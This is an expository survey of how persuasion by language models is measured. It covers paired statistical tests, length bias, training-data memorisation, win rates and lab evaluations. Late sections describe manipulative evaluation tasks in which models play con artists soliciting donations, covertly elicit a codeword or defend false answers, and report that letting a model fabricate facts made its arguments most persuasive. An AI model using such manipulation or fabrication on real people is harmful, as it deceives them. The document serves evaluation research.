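When two methods judge the same pairs, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Both methods get many of the same pairs right or wrong, and those pairs say nothing about which method is better. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one method is right. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, equally accurate methods should have similar values of b and c. The test statistic is:

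(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, which means a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally accurate.

Labruna and colleagues used this test to compare their trained classifier with the plain average of the six strategy scores. Only o3 improved significantly (p = 0.03), with accuracy rising from 60.6% to 64.5%, or about 32 more correct pairs. The paper doesn't give b and c, but values of 124 and 92 would fit, since 32²/216 is about 4.7, which corresponds to p = 0.03. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of pairs would give a p-value of about 0.10, and the gain would no longer be significant.

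Even o3's result is fairly weak evidence. The comparison covered five models, and if the classifier made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23%, assuming independent tests. A simple correction for five tests lowers the threshold to 0.01, which o3's result doesn't meet.

The paper reports no McNemar test for the zero-shot gains from plain scoring with the original post to the averaged strategy scores. Gemma's gain was the largest, at 27 pairs, and would be statistically significant only if exactly one of the two methods was right on fewer than about 190 pairs. The gains of one or two points for Llama, Gemini 2.0 and o3 are even harder to establish. If exactly one method is right on a quarter of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy requires about 4,900 pairs, more than the 4,263 in the whole Winning Arguments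 data set.

### What repeated runs can't correct

Repeating a test averages out random variation but not consistent bias. A judge that favours the second message because of its position will tend to do so in every run, and greedy decoding will make that preference look perfectly reliable. Dementaviciute and colleagues make the same point about judges that prefer longer answers.

A model can be stable but inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini was the most stable of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, with a kappa of 0.900 between runs, but it had the lowest agreement with the posters, at 0.079. To detect a bias, researchers have to change its suspected cause, for example by swapping the messages or matching their lengths.

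### What a study should report

Readers need the following details to repeat a persuasion test and judge how precise its results are:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and the service or hardware that ran it
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model accepted them
- the reasoning or effort level, the limit on output length, and whether the answer came before or after any analysis
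- the sampling seed and the item-selection seed, separately
- the number of repeated runs and the share of items on which the answer changed
- the number of pairs and of separate threads, with a confidence interval for each score
- the values of b and c for each comparison between methods, and how many comparisons the team made
- the number of unusable answers and how the team scored them

Publishing the model's answer to every pair would be better still, because other researchers could then calculate the intervals and run the paired tests themselves, even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

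## Which features of a text do models reward, and do they remember the answers?

On ChangeMyView, longer replies and replies with links do better with both people and language models. Replies that bring in new content do better with people but worse with models. The longer reply wins in about 60% of pairs, so a judge can score above chance without weighing the arguments. The original threads may also have been in the models' training data, but a test of one model found no sign that the model remembered which replies had won.

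### How to read an odds ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. If replies with links had a 60% chance of earning a delta, their odds would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If replies without links had a 50% chance, their odds would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the odds ratio for links would be 1.5 / 1 = 1.5.

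An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with success, and a ratio below 1 with failure. The probability changes less than the ratio may suggest. For example, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises a 50% chance to 53%, and a ratio of 0.91 lowers it to 48%.

### Where people and models differ

Chen and colleagues measured nine features of the posts and replies in their rebuilt pairs. They fitted one logistic regression to the posters' deltas and another to the verdicts of all eight models in the role of the poster. Each odds ratio below is adjusted for the other features and appears to be for an increase of one standard deviation, which is how the team scaled features in a larger version of the analysis.

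| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| New content in the reply | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Length of the post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
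| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

The ninth feature, definitive words in the post, had a ratio below 1 for both.

The clearest disagreement is over new content, which the team measured as one minus the Jaccard similarity between the reply and the post. In the library example, the librarian's job applications and benefit forms count as new content because the post doesn't mention them. Tan and colleagues found in 2016 that winning replies differ more from the post in their content words than losing ones do. Their finding shows that the human result doesn't depend on one way of pairing the replies, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies use the same forum data.

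*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used trained classifiers to label social and political comments from the forum by what they convey, and adjusted the labels for length. Comments that earned a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity, such as shared interests or outlooks. Posters may therefore respond best to someone who tells them something new while showing common ground.

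Confident wording helped only with people, and only slightly, since a ratio of 1.07 raises a 50% chance to about 52%. This doesn't mean that overstating a case persuades people. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had GPT-5.4 mini rate the replies in 800 Winning Arguments pairs on 29 features. In 59.6% of pairs, the winning reply got the higher rating for narrowing its claim or admitting exceptions. The two results are compatible because a reply can qualify its claim in this way and still use words like "certainly".

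The ratios for the original post need more caution. Chen and colleagues matched every winning reply with a losing reply to the same post, so exactly half the replies to each post in their data earned a delta, whatever the post's length. The human ratio of 0.95 can therefore come only from the adjustment for other features, for instance if long posts attract long replies. Models could still accept fewer replies to long posts, and their ratio of 0.83 suggests they did. This matters little in a pairwise test, because both replies answer the same post.

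The models' regression also had more data, because it pooled eight verdicts on every reply. This probably explains why lists were significant only for models, even though the two ratios are almost the same. The eight verdicts are not independent, so an analysis that treats them as independent will make the models' ratios look more precise than they are.

When the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, most of their ratios moved closer to the human ones. One exception was reply length, which the models already weighted less than people did and weighted even less as observers.

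### Emotion, logic and credibility

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to logic or evidence, to emotion or empathy, and to credibility, such as personal experience or an expert source. Replies could contain any combination. About 41% appealed only to logic or evidence, and models accepted 50.1% of those.

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies (%) | Earned a delta (%) | Accepted by models, on average (%) |
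|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| Credibility only | 0.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |
| Emotion and credibility | At most 1.5 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 15.2 | 57.1 | 65.9 |

The team concludes that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. The figures for emotion rest on only about 60 replies (1% of 6,032). Of these, 41.7%, or roughly 25, earned a delta, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 54%. The models' 24.3% is below that range, so there is probably a gap, but it could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. Only about 13 replies relied on credibility alone, and four of them earned a delta, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

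The evidence on credibility comes mainly from replies that combine it with other appeals, and models accepted more of these replies than people did. Some of that difference may be leniency, since four of the eight models accepted more than half of all replies. Length may also explain the high success rate of replies with all three appeals, because these replies are probably longer and the success rates aren't adjusted for length.

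The labels are fairly reliable but not exact. On a sample of 100 replies, two members of the team agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.660, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them at 0.570 and 0.735. Errors matter most for rare categories such as "emotion only", because a reply is moved there whenever the labeller overlooks its logical argument.

Freeborn and colleagues used ten categories of strategy on the same forum and got different results. Conceding points and building empathy were associated with earning deltas, while appeals to credibility and to emotion made no significant difference. Replies that challenged the poster's assumptions or changed the subject did worse, and those that used logic and evidence did slightly worse. The two studies disagree less about emotion than they seem to, because they define it differently. Freeborn and colleagues separated empathy from emotional language, which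 they grouped with personal attacks, whereas Chen and colleagues counted empathy as an emotional appeal. People may respond well to being understood and badly to being attacked, and a single label for "emotion" would not separate the two responses.

### What agreement among models means

The eight models in the study by Chen and colleagues agreed with one another more than with the posters. The lowest kappa between two models was 0.190, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, but this understates their similarity. GLM accepted 32.5% of replies and Gemini 79.6%. With rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed 0.22 even if Gemini accepts every reply that GLM does. A kappa of 0.190 means that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies GLM accepted, so the two models seem to have ranked the replies in a similar order despite their large difference in strictness.

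Noisy deltas would produce some of this pattern even if the models judged well, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the models share a mistaken idea of persuasion. Suppose two judges always pick the stronger reply, which earns the delta 70% of the time. The judges would agree with each other on every pair but with the posters on only 70%. The result for new content is better evidence of a real difference, because random noise in the deltas would pull the human odds ratio towards 1 but wouldn't put people and models on opposite sides of 1.

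Agreement with other models is also a poor guide to accuracy. Labruna and colleagues compared the scores that five models gave for each persuasion strategy, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa ranged from 0.098 to 0.552, and o3 generally agreed least with the others. Yet a trained classifier made the most accurate predictions when it combined o3's scores. Checking an LLM judge against a second model may therefore reward it for making the same errors.

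### Can a judge succeed by following length alone?

Arnaudo and colleagues repeated the 2016 word-count test on 800 of the 807 test pairs, leaving out those with a reply under 20 or over 1,200 words. Judging by length alone gave the right answer in 59.3% of pairs, close to the original 60%. GPT-5.4 mini, which compared the two replies directly in both orders, was right in 56.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model may not be worse than the length rule, but the results show no evidence that it is better.

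Length may also explain much of the difference that the 29 features showed between winning and losing replies. Nineteen features were significantly more pronounced in the winning replies, and none in the losing ones. The strongest was concrete examples, which favoured the winner in 60.4% of pairs, barely more than length did. A longer reply has more room for examples, evidence and exceptions, so it would tend to get higher ratings on most of these features. A classifier trained on all 29 ratings reached 62.6% accuracy, about three points above length alone.

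A simple calculation can show how far a judge relies on length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. If the longer reply wins in 60% of pairs, these three invented judges all have the same overall accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy when the longer reply won (%) | Accuracy when the shorter reply won (%) | Length bias (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
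|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Leans towards length | 70 | 45 | 25 | 60 |
| Follows only length | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Some length bias is reasonable on these data because longer replies won more often. It becomes a problem when researchers use the judge to score new text, since a writer can add words without adding anything persuasive.

Model judges may favour length more than people do in some settings and less in others. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. On ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found that length had a higher odds ratio for people than for models, so a bias towards long replies doesn't seem to be why models do so poorly there.

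Researchers can remove length as a shortcut by matching the replies for length or by shortening the longer one. When Tan and colleagues shortened the longer reply in each pair, winning replies still had more links, calmer language and content words that differed more from the post's. Other differences vanished or reversed. Shortening a reply can remove the best part of its argument, so a feature that no longer predicts success may still have contributed to the full reply's success.

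Labruna and colleagues used long general prompts as a control. These prompts matched only the length of the instructions, so they don't show whether the models favoured long replies.

### Could a model remember who won?

The threads in Winning Arguments date from 2013 to 2015 and were public, so they may be in the training data of every model discussed here. Each successful thread includes the poster's delta and an explanation of it. A model that had memorised a thread could give the right answer without judging either reply.

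Arnaudo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini for this kind of memory. They used 1,600 exchanges, each a post and one reply. Half the replies had earned a delta and half had not, and each group was split evenly between the training and held-out portions of Winning Arguments. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

The model judged every exchange under two prompts. One described the text only as an online discussion, while the other named ChangeMyView and explained what a delta is. The post and reply were the same in both, with identifying details removed. The researchers reasoned that naming the source should make a memorised outcome easier to retrieve, so if the model had memorised outcomes, it should be more accurate under the second prompt.

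| GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy (%) | Forum unnamed | Forum named |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Replies that earned a delta | 37.9 | 43–46 |
| Replies that did not | 69.4 | 62–64 |

Naming the forum in the prompt changed accuracy by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 2.3), but it flipped the model's verdict on 23% of exchanges. The model was right only without the name on 185 of these and only with it on 184. It answered yes more often when the prompt named the forum, for both winning and losing replies. In signal detection terms, the name shifted the model's cutoff for answering yes but left its sensitivity unchanged, with a d′ of about 0.2 under both prompts.

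The result rules out a large benefit from naming the forum. If the name had let the model recall some outcomes without affecting its other answers, each recalled outcome would have had a 46% chance of correcting an error. To gain 2.3 points, the top of the interval, the model would have had to recall the outcomes of about 5% of the exchanges.

The test can't detect memories that the text triggers by itself, because they would help equally under both prompts. But the low overall accuracy limits how common they could be. If the model had recalled some outcomes and guessed the rest at random, an accuracy of 53.6% would mean it recalled about 7% of all outcomes, or 12% at the top of the confidence interval.

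Removing identifying details may also have removed cues that would have prompted recall in an ordinary test. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and a larger one might remember more. The experiment had no positive control, such as a set of famous threads that the model was known to have memorised, so it is unclear whether naming the forum would prompt recall even if the model had memorised a thread. Including both portions of the data does not help much, because "held-out" means that Tan and colleagues kept those pairs from their own classifiers in 2016, and a model built years later could have been trained on both portions.

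### Testing on newer data

A more direct approach is to use texts that didn't exist when the model was trained. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a benchmark of verbal puzzles published weekly, found no statistically significant difference in models' accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). A persuasion test could similarly compare old and new ChangeMyView pairs. Lower accuracy on the new pairs would suggest that the model remembered the old ones, but it could also mean that the forum's users or subjects had changed. The named-forum test avoids that problem by using the same exchanges twice.

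It is also hard to tell which texts are too new to be in a model's training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that a model's stated knowledge cutoff usually describes only the first and largest stage of training, and that developers may use newer material in later stages. Its example is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its training data could include a physics exam from July 2025. It is safer to use only texts published after the model's release.

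Labruna and colleagues argued that memory couldn't explain their results on Anthropic's persuasion data because, they said, the data appeared after the cutoffs of the models they used. But Anthropic released the data in 2024, and the version of o3 they tested dates from April 2025, so o3 could have seen the data by the stricter rule.

Newer ChangeMyView threads bring a different problem, because the same kinds of model that the test is meant to evaluate may have written some of the winning replies. Dönmez and Falenska could be certain that no language model had written the comments they studied, since all of them dated from before 2016.

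## How is persuasive text written by models scored?

Researchers usually have a model write a text, then pair it with a reference text and ask people, an LLM judge or a trained scorer which is more persuasive. The model's score is how often its texts win, or by how much.

### From old replies to new ones

A newly written text has no recorded outcome, so researchers use a judge's choice to score it. A researcher could, for example, give a model the post about public libraries, have it write a reply, and ask a judge whether that reply or the librarian's is more persuasive.

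The *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an OpenAI test much like this one. Other studies changed the writing task, the reference or the judge.

| Study | What the model writes | What the text is compared with | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauli and colleagues | A rewrite of a short text | The original text | Annotators, then a trained scorer |
| Elaraby and colleagues | A rationale for preferring one argument | Other models' rationales | Crowd workers and GPT-4 |
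| Anthropic | An argument for a claim | Human arguments for the same claim | Readers, through their change in agreement |
| OpenAI | A reply to a ChangeMyView post | Human replies | Human graders |

### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry scale

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model's texts win, with a tie usually counting as half a win. If a judge prefers the model's text in 60 of 100 comparisons, prefers the reference text in 20 and calls 20 a tie, the win rate is (60 + 10) / 100 = 70%. A model with 40 wins, 60 ties and no losses would also score 70%, so it helps to report ties separately.

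The Bradley–Terry model converts win rates into strengths on a common scale. It gives each writer i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If p is the probability that i beats j, solving for the gap in strength gives:

θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap in strength between two writers is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so people call this the log-odds scale. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and a 50% win rate to a gap of 0. Only the gaps are meaningful, so researchers can set any one writer's strength to 0.

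The scale is most useful with several writers. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. The gaps between their strengths add up to 1.69, so A should beat C in about 84%. If A actually beats C in only 75%, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit puts neighbouring writers 0.66 apart, which predicts win rates of 66%, 66% and 79%. A poor fit can mean that persuasiveness doesn't lie on a single scale, for instance because C's style works well against A's.

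Estimating a win rate precisely also takes many comparisons. With 100 independent comparisons, a 70% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.45 to 1.32 in log-odds.

### Rewriting texts to sound more persuasive

Pauli and colleagues built their Persuasive-Pairs data from texts of 75 to 300 characters, taken from clickbait posts, US presidential debates, news articles containing propaganda techniques, and the Persuasion for Good and Winning Arguments datasets. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrote half the texts to sound more persuasive and half to sound less persuasive, keeping them roughly the same length. The prompt included suggestions such as emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration.

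Annotators then compared each rewrite with its original on the six-point scale described earlier. Their guide named many of the same devices. Only 18 people supplied the final ratings, and one of them did about a quarter of the work. The team replaced ratings that failed quality checks, one of which required a minimum agreement with other annotators. Replacing those ratings probably raised the reported agreement of 0.61 somewhat.

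The models reduced persuasiveness more reliably than they increased it. Annotators mostly agreed that the "less persuasive" rewrites were less persuasive, regardless of the model or the source of the text. They agreed less often that the "more persuasive" rewrites were more persuasive, and for texts from Winning Arguments their agreement was no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made these texts harder for both models and annotators. They had also selected comments with many upvotes, which may have left less room for improvement.

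Hiring annotators for every new model would be slow, so the team trained a scorer. They converted "marginally", "moderately" and "heavily" to 1, 2 and 3, making the number positive if the annotator preferred the original and negative if they preferred the rewrite. Suppose one annotator moderately prefers the rewrite, another heavily prefers it, and a third marginally prefers the original. The average is (−2 − 3 + 1) / 3 = −1.33, and the scorer learns to predict this number from the two texts.

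The scorer is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model far smaller than the ones it rates. It processes each pair in both orders and averages the results, which cancels any constant preference for one position. On pairs left out of its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the annotators' averages, compared with 0.388 for a prediction based only on the difference in length. It also worked well on sources and a model excluded from training, but it tended to underestimate the largest differences.

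For the benchmark, five models rewrote 200 new texts. When the models were told to be more persuasive, only the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed significantly from the others, so the scorer couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from Llama 2 on this task. Llama 3 was the best at reducing persuasive language.

All five models also made the text less persuasive when they were asked simply to paraphrase it. Annotators confirmed this for Llama 3, favouring the original over its neutral paraphrase by an average of 1.13, compared with the scorer's prediction of 0.77. The originals came from sources such as clickbait and propaganda, so even a careful paraphrase could easily lose some of their force.

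Changing the system prompt had a large effect. When Llama 3 played a tabloid journalist, its neutral paraphrases typically sounded more persuasive than the originals, and much more persuasive than the ones it wrote as a journalist at a scientific magazine. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues further study how users' instructions affect persuasive language and whether it differs with the group a message targets.

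Length also affects scores. GPT-4's rewrites scored as much more persuasive once the team removed the length limit, and the benchmark used prompts without one. But length doesn't seem to have determined how the models ranked, at least in a later adaptation. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same scorer on fifteen models, and correcting for length barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.93).

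### Writing a rationale for a choice

Elaraby and colleagues had nine models choose the better of two arguments on the same side of a debate and write a rationale for the choice. The arguments came from IBM's data sets. The team calls this zero-shot, although the prompt included two examples of the output format, one for each possible winner.

The team kept only the pairs on which all nine models had picked the annotators' preferred argument, so that it could compare rationales for the same choice. This left 30 of 400 pairs from one data set and 144 of 1,534 from the other. Crowd workers compared rationales for the first set two at a time and could call them equally persuasive. GPT-4 also judged each pair of rationales in both orders, and the team counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

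Each rationale earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The team ranked the rationales for each pair of arguments by points and then averaged each model's ranks. A higher average means a more persuasive model. The team excluded two of the nine models because their rationales too often were incoherent or merely repeated the argument.

| Model that wrote the rationale | Average rank from people | Average rank from GPT-4 |
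|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-chat | 7.00 | 6.18 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.18 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.36 | 3.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.63 | 4.18 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 3.14 | 3.42 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 2.28 | 2.14 |

People and GPT-4 ranked the same model first and agreed on most of the order, but they ordered two pairs of neighbouring models differently. The feature most closely linked to a high rank was contrast, meaning that the rationale also explained what was wrong with the other argument. Longer rationales also did better. Among rationales of similar length, contrast still made a significant difference, but new information did not.

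The team then told Llama2-7B-chat to write two sentences supporting its choice and two refuting the alternative. Its average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65. GPT-4 was the only judge of these new rationales, so it's unclear how much people would have noticed the improvement.

Models that chose more accurately did not write significantly more persuasive rationales. On the larger data set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched the annotators' choices less often than the two Vicuna models, but GPT-4 rated the GPT models' rationales as more persuasive. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so a moderate correlation could still exist. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a model's accuracy at choosing can stand in for a measure of how persuasively it writes.

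### Checking the judges against people

Dementaviciute and colleagues later compared two LLM judges with 211 of the human verdicts from this study. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as people in 77% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70). GPT-4-turbo, an older model, had a kappa of 0.46.

Random errors by a judge pull scores towards 50%, as noisy labels do. Suppose people would prefer a model's text in 80% of comparisons, and an LLM judge reverses their verdict at random in 20%. The measured win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the gap on the log-odds scale shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Such errors make the models' scores more similar but don't change their expected order.

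Disagreements between model judges average out over many comparisons. Dementaviciute and colleagues had fifteen models write rationales for 100 pairs of arguments and compared each rationale with one GPT-4 wrote for the same choice. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the comparisons. Their individual verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.64, but their rankings of the fifteen models correlated at 0.97. Averaging would not remove a bias that both judges share.

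### Anthropic's experiment

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment mentioned earlier, which scored arguments by how much they changed readers' views. The team chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as the regulation of AI companions, and wrote a claim for each side. For each claim, three people competing for a bonus wrote arguments of about 250 words.

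Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for expert rhetoric and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Each argument's score was the average change in three readers' support for the claim, on the 1-to-7 scale described earlier.

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was about as persuasive as the human writers, with no statistically significant difference. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Most readers' ratings moved by one point or not at all. As a control, the team showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these had almost no effect. The prompt that allowed fabrication produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

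The team also tried using models in place of human readers to score the arguments, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements. The post does not report the size of the correlation. The team suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

Noise in the readers' ratings could be another cause. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, compared people who had read the same argument and started from the same rating, and found that their changes in support correlated only weakly. Three GPT models predicted a reader's change nearly as well as another reader's change did, although they generally overestimated how much readers changed.

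If, for example, the changes of any two readers correlate at 0.1, the average of three readers has a reliability of 3 × 0.1 / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.25. Even a perfect scorer would then correlate with that average at only √0.25 = 0.5. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence that models can't judge persuasiveness, but it doesn't support replacing readers with models either.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation

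OpenAI collected ChangeMyView posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human graders saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such ratings to calculate the chance that a random AI reply was rated higher than a random human one. This is a win rate based on independent scores, much like the AUC described earlier.

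GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between about 80% and 90%, or 1.4 to 2.2 in log-odds. OpenAI reserved "superhuman" for scores above 95%, or 2.9. It rated o1 a "medium" persuasion risk and described its arguments as about as persuasive as human writing. That description seems modest, given that o1 won about 80% or more of its comparisons.

The graders had not written the posts, so the replies weren't addressed to their views, and they awarded no deltas. Their scores are opinions about how persuasive the replies were, even though the material came from a forum that records when people change their minds. In the system card, OpenAI doesn't say how it treated ties, which are common on a five-point scale, or whether the AI replies were longer than the human ones.

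OpenAI also asked people to choose between political messages from two of its models. A version of o1 without safety mitigations had a win rate of 47.1%, slightly behind GPT-4o. The version with mitigations refused to write the messages, so it received no score.

### What the laboratories do now

OpenAI was still using the ChangeMyView evaluation in January 2025, when its *o3-mini System Card* gave that model the same "medium" rating. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to track dangerous capabilities. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

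In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on the framework's list of risks for further research.

Dementaviciute and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had added manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before releasing a model. The European code of practice mentioned earlier also covers it. A win rate for ordinary persuasive writing measures only part of that risk, because manipulation can depend on deceiving someone over the course of a conversation.

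### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may prefer text by models from its own developer because the style is similar to its own. Those models may also win because they write better, so a researcher needs to compare the judge with people on the same texts. If the judge gives those models a 65% win rate and people give them 55%, the log-odds are 0.62 and 0.20, so the judge favours them by 0.42 more than people do.

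The ranks from Elaraby and colleagues allow a rough check for self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own rationales the same average rank as people did, which is no sign of it. GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5 higher than people did by 0.82 and Llama2-70B-chat lower by the same amount, as would be expected if it preferred OpenAI's style. However, its ranks for the two Vicuna models also differed from people's by about 0.6, in opposite directions, so differences of this size may be noise.

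GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced closely matching rankings, which suggests that bias towards their own developers' models had little effect on the overall order in that test. Dementaviciute and colleagues don't rule out such a bias. Only three of their fifteen models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bias towards those three could leave most of the ranking intact.

Researchers can add a term for family to the Bradley–Terry model, just as they can for position bias:

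ln(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ − θⱼ + γ

Here γ is the bonus when i belongs to the judge's family and j does not. With only one judge, the data can't separate γ from the strengths, because a high win rate could come from either. Separating them requires judges from several developers or human verdicts on some of the pairs. If all the LLM judges prefer machine-written text to human writing, only a comparison with the human verdicts will reveal it.

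### How the reference changes the score

Strong models get similar scores when the reference text is weak. If two models are 3 and 4 points stronger than the reference on the log-odds scale, they win 95% and 98% of comparisons. Against a reference as strong as the first model, they would win 50% and 73%. Any test that keeps an old model's text as its reference runs this risk as new models improve. The fixed GPT-4 rationales still separated the fifteen models well in 2026, since rankings from random halves of the test agreed closely.

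When models are ranked, each model's score depends on which others are included. Elaraby and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the rationales again after adding two improved versions of Llama2-7B-chat. The average rank of GPT-4's own rationales rose from 5.92 to 7.21 on the same set of argument pairs, largely because there were more rationales to outrank. Average ranks from the two comparisons therefore can't be compared directly.

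A rewrite is scored against the original text, and a dull original is easier to improve than a good one, so models' scores are comparable only if they rewrite the same texts. Even then, a score that favours the rewrite means only that the rewrite seemed more persuasive than the original, which may have been very weak.

### Scoring how persuasive a text looks

A judge who picks the more persuasive text may be responding to features that seem persuasive but do little to change minds, such as confidence or vivid language. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) argues that the only reliable measure is the change in real people's attitudes after they read a model's text or talk to the model.

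The difference could reverse some results. Anthropic found that rhetorical and emotional language persuaded readers less than logic and evidence, including false evidence. The annotation guide that Pauli and colleagues used lists emotional appeals and loaded language among the signs of persuasive writing. A model could raise its score on their benchmark by adding the kind of language that persuaded Anthropic's readers less. Single sentences and 250-word arguments may work differently, though. In the library example, an annotator following the guide might well choose the line about the city's soul, which the poster ignored.

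## Do different persuasion tests rank models alike?

Different persuasion tests mostly don't rank models alike. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, and seven of the models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and it was zero among the five frontier models. The tests disagree partly because models refuse certain tasks and partly because some tests track general capability more closely than others.

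### Nine tests on the same models

Dementaviciute and colleagues chose published tests whose code was public and ran without extensive changes. They left out tournaments such as social deduction games, where a model's result depends on which other models take part. The table uses their short names for the tests.

| Test | What the model does | What the score measures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuades a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | Rational |
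| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a claim on a social or political issue | Change in stated support | Rational |
| Rationale | Justifies a choice between two arguments | Wins against GPT-4's rationale | Rational |
| Rewrite Text | Makes a short text more persuasive | Trained scorer's comparison with the original | Rational |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt, from 1 to 5 | Rational |
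| False Claim | Writes a paragraph supporting a false answer | How often the persuadee then gives that answer | Manipulative |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist asking for a donation | Dollars donated, out of 100 | Manipulative |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Share of games won | Manipulative |
| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer in a three-way debate | How far the other two move towards it | Manipulative |

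The Rationale and Rewrite Text tests adapt work by Elaraby and colleagues and by Pauli and colleagues. OpenAI designed MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The Benign Request prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies, but the team classed the test as rational persuasion because a model can succeed without using them.

The team tested fifteen models. It ran ten on its own machines, including Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. It used the other five, which it calls the frontier models, through their providers: GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5.

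Seven of the tests need a simulated persuadee, which was always GPT-4.1-mini, and three need an LLM judge, which was always GPT-4o. In three of the original tests, each model played its own persuadee, so a model that was hard to convince could have looked like a weak persuader. Using the same persuadee for every model removes this problem, but it should also make the rankings more similar, because every test that needs a persuadee rewards whatever works on GPT-4.1-mini.

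### How little the rankings have in common

Spearman's rank correlation shows how similarly two tests order the same models. If there are n models and no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

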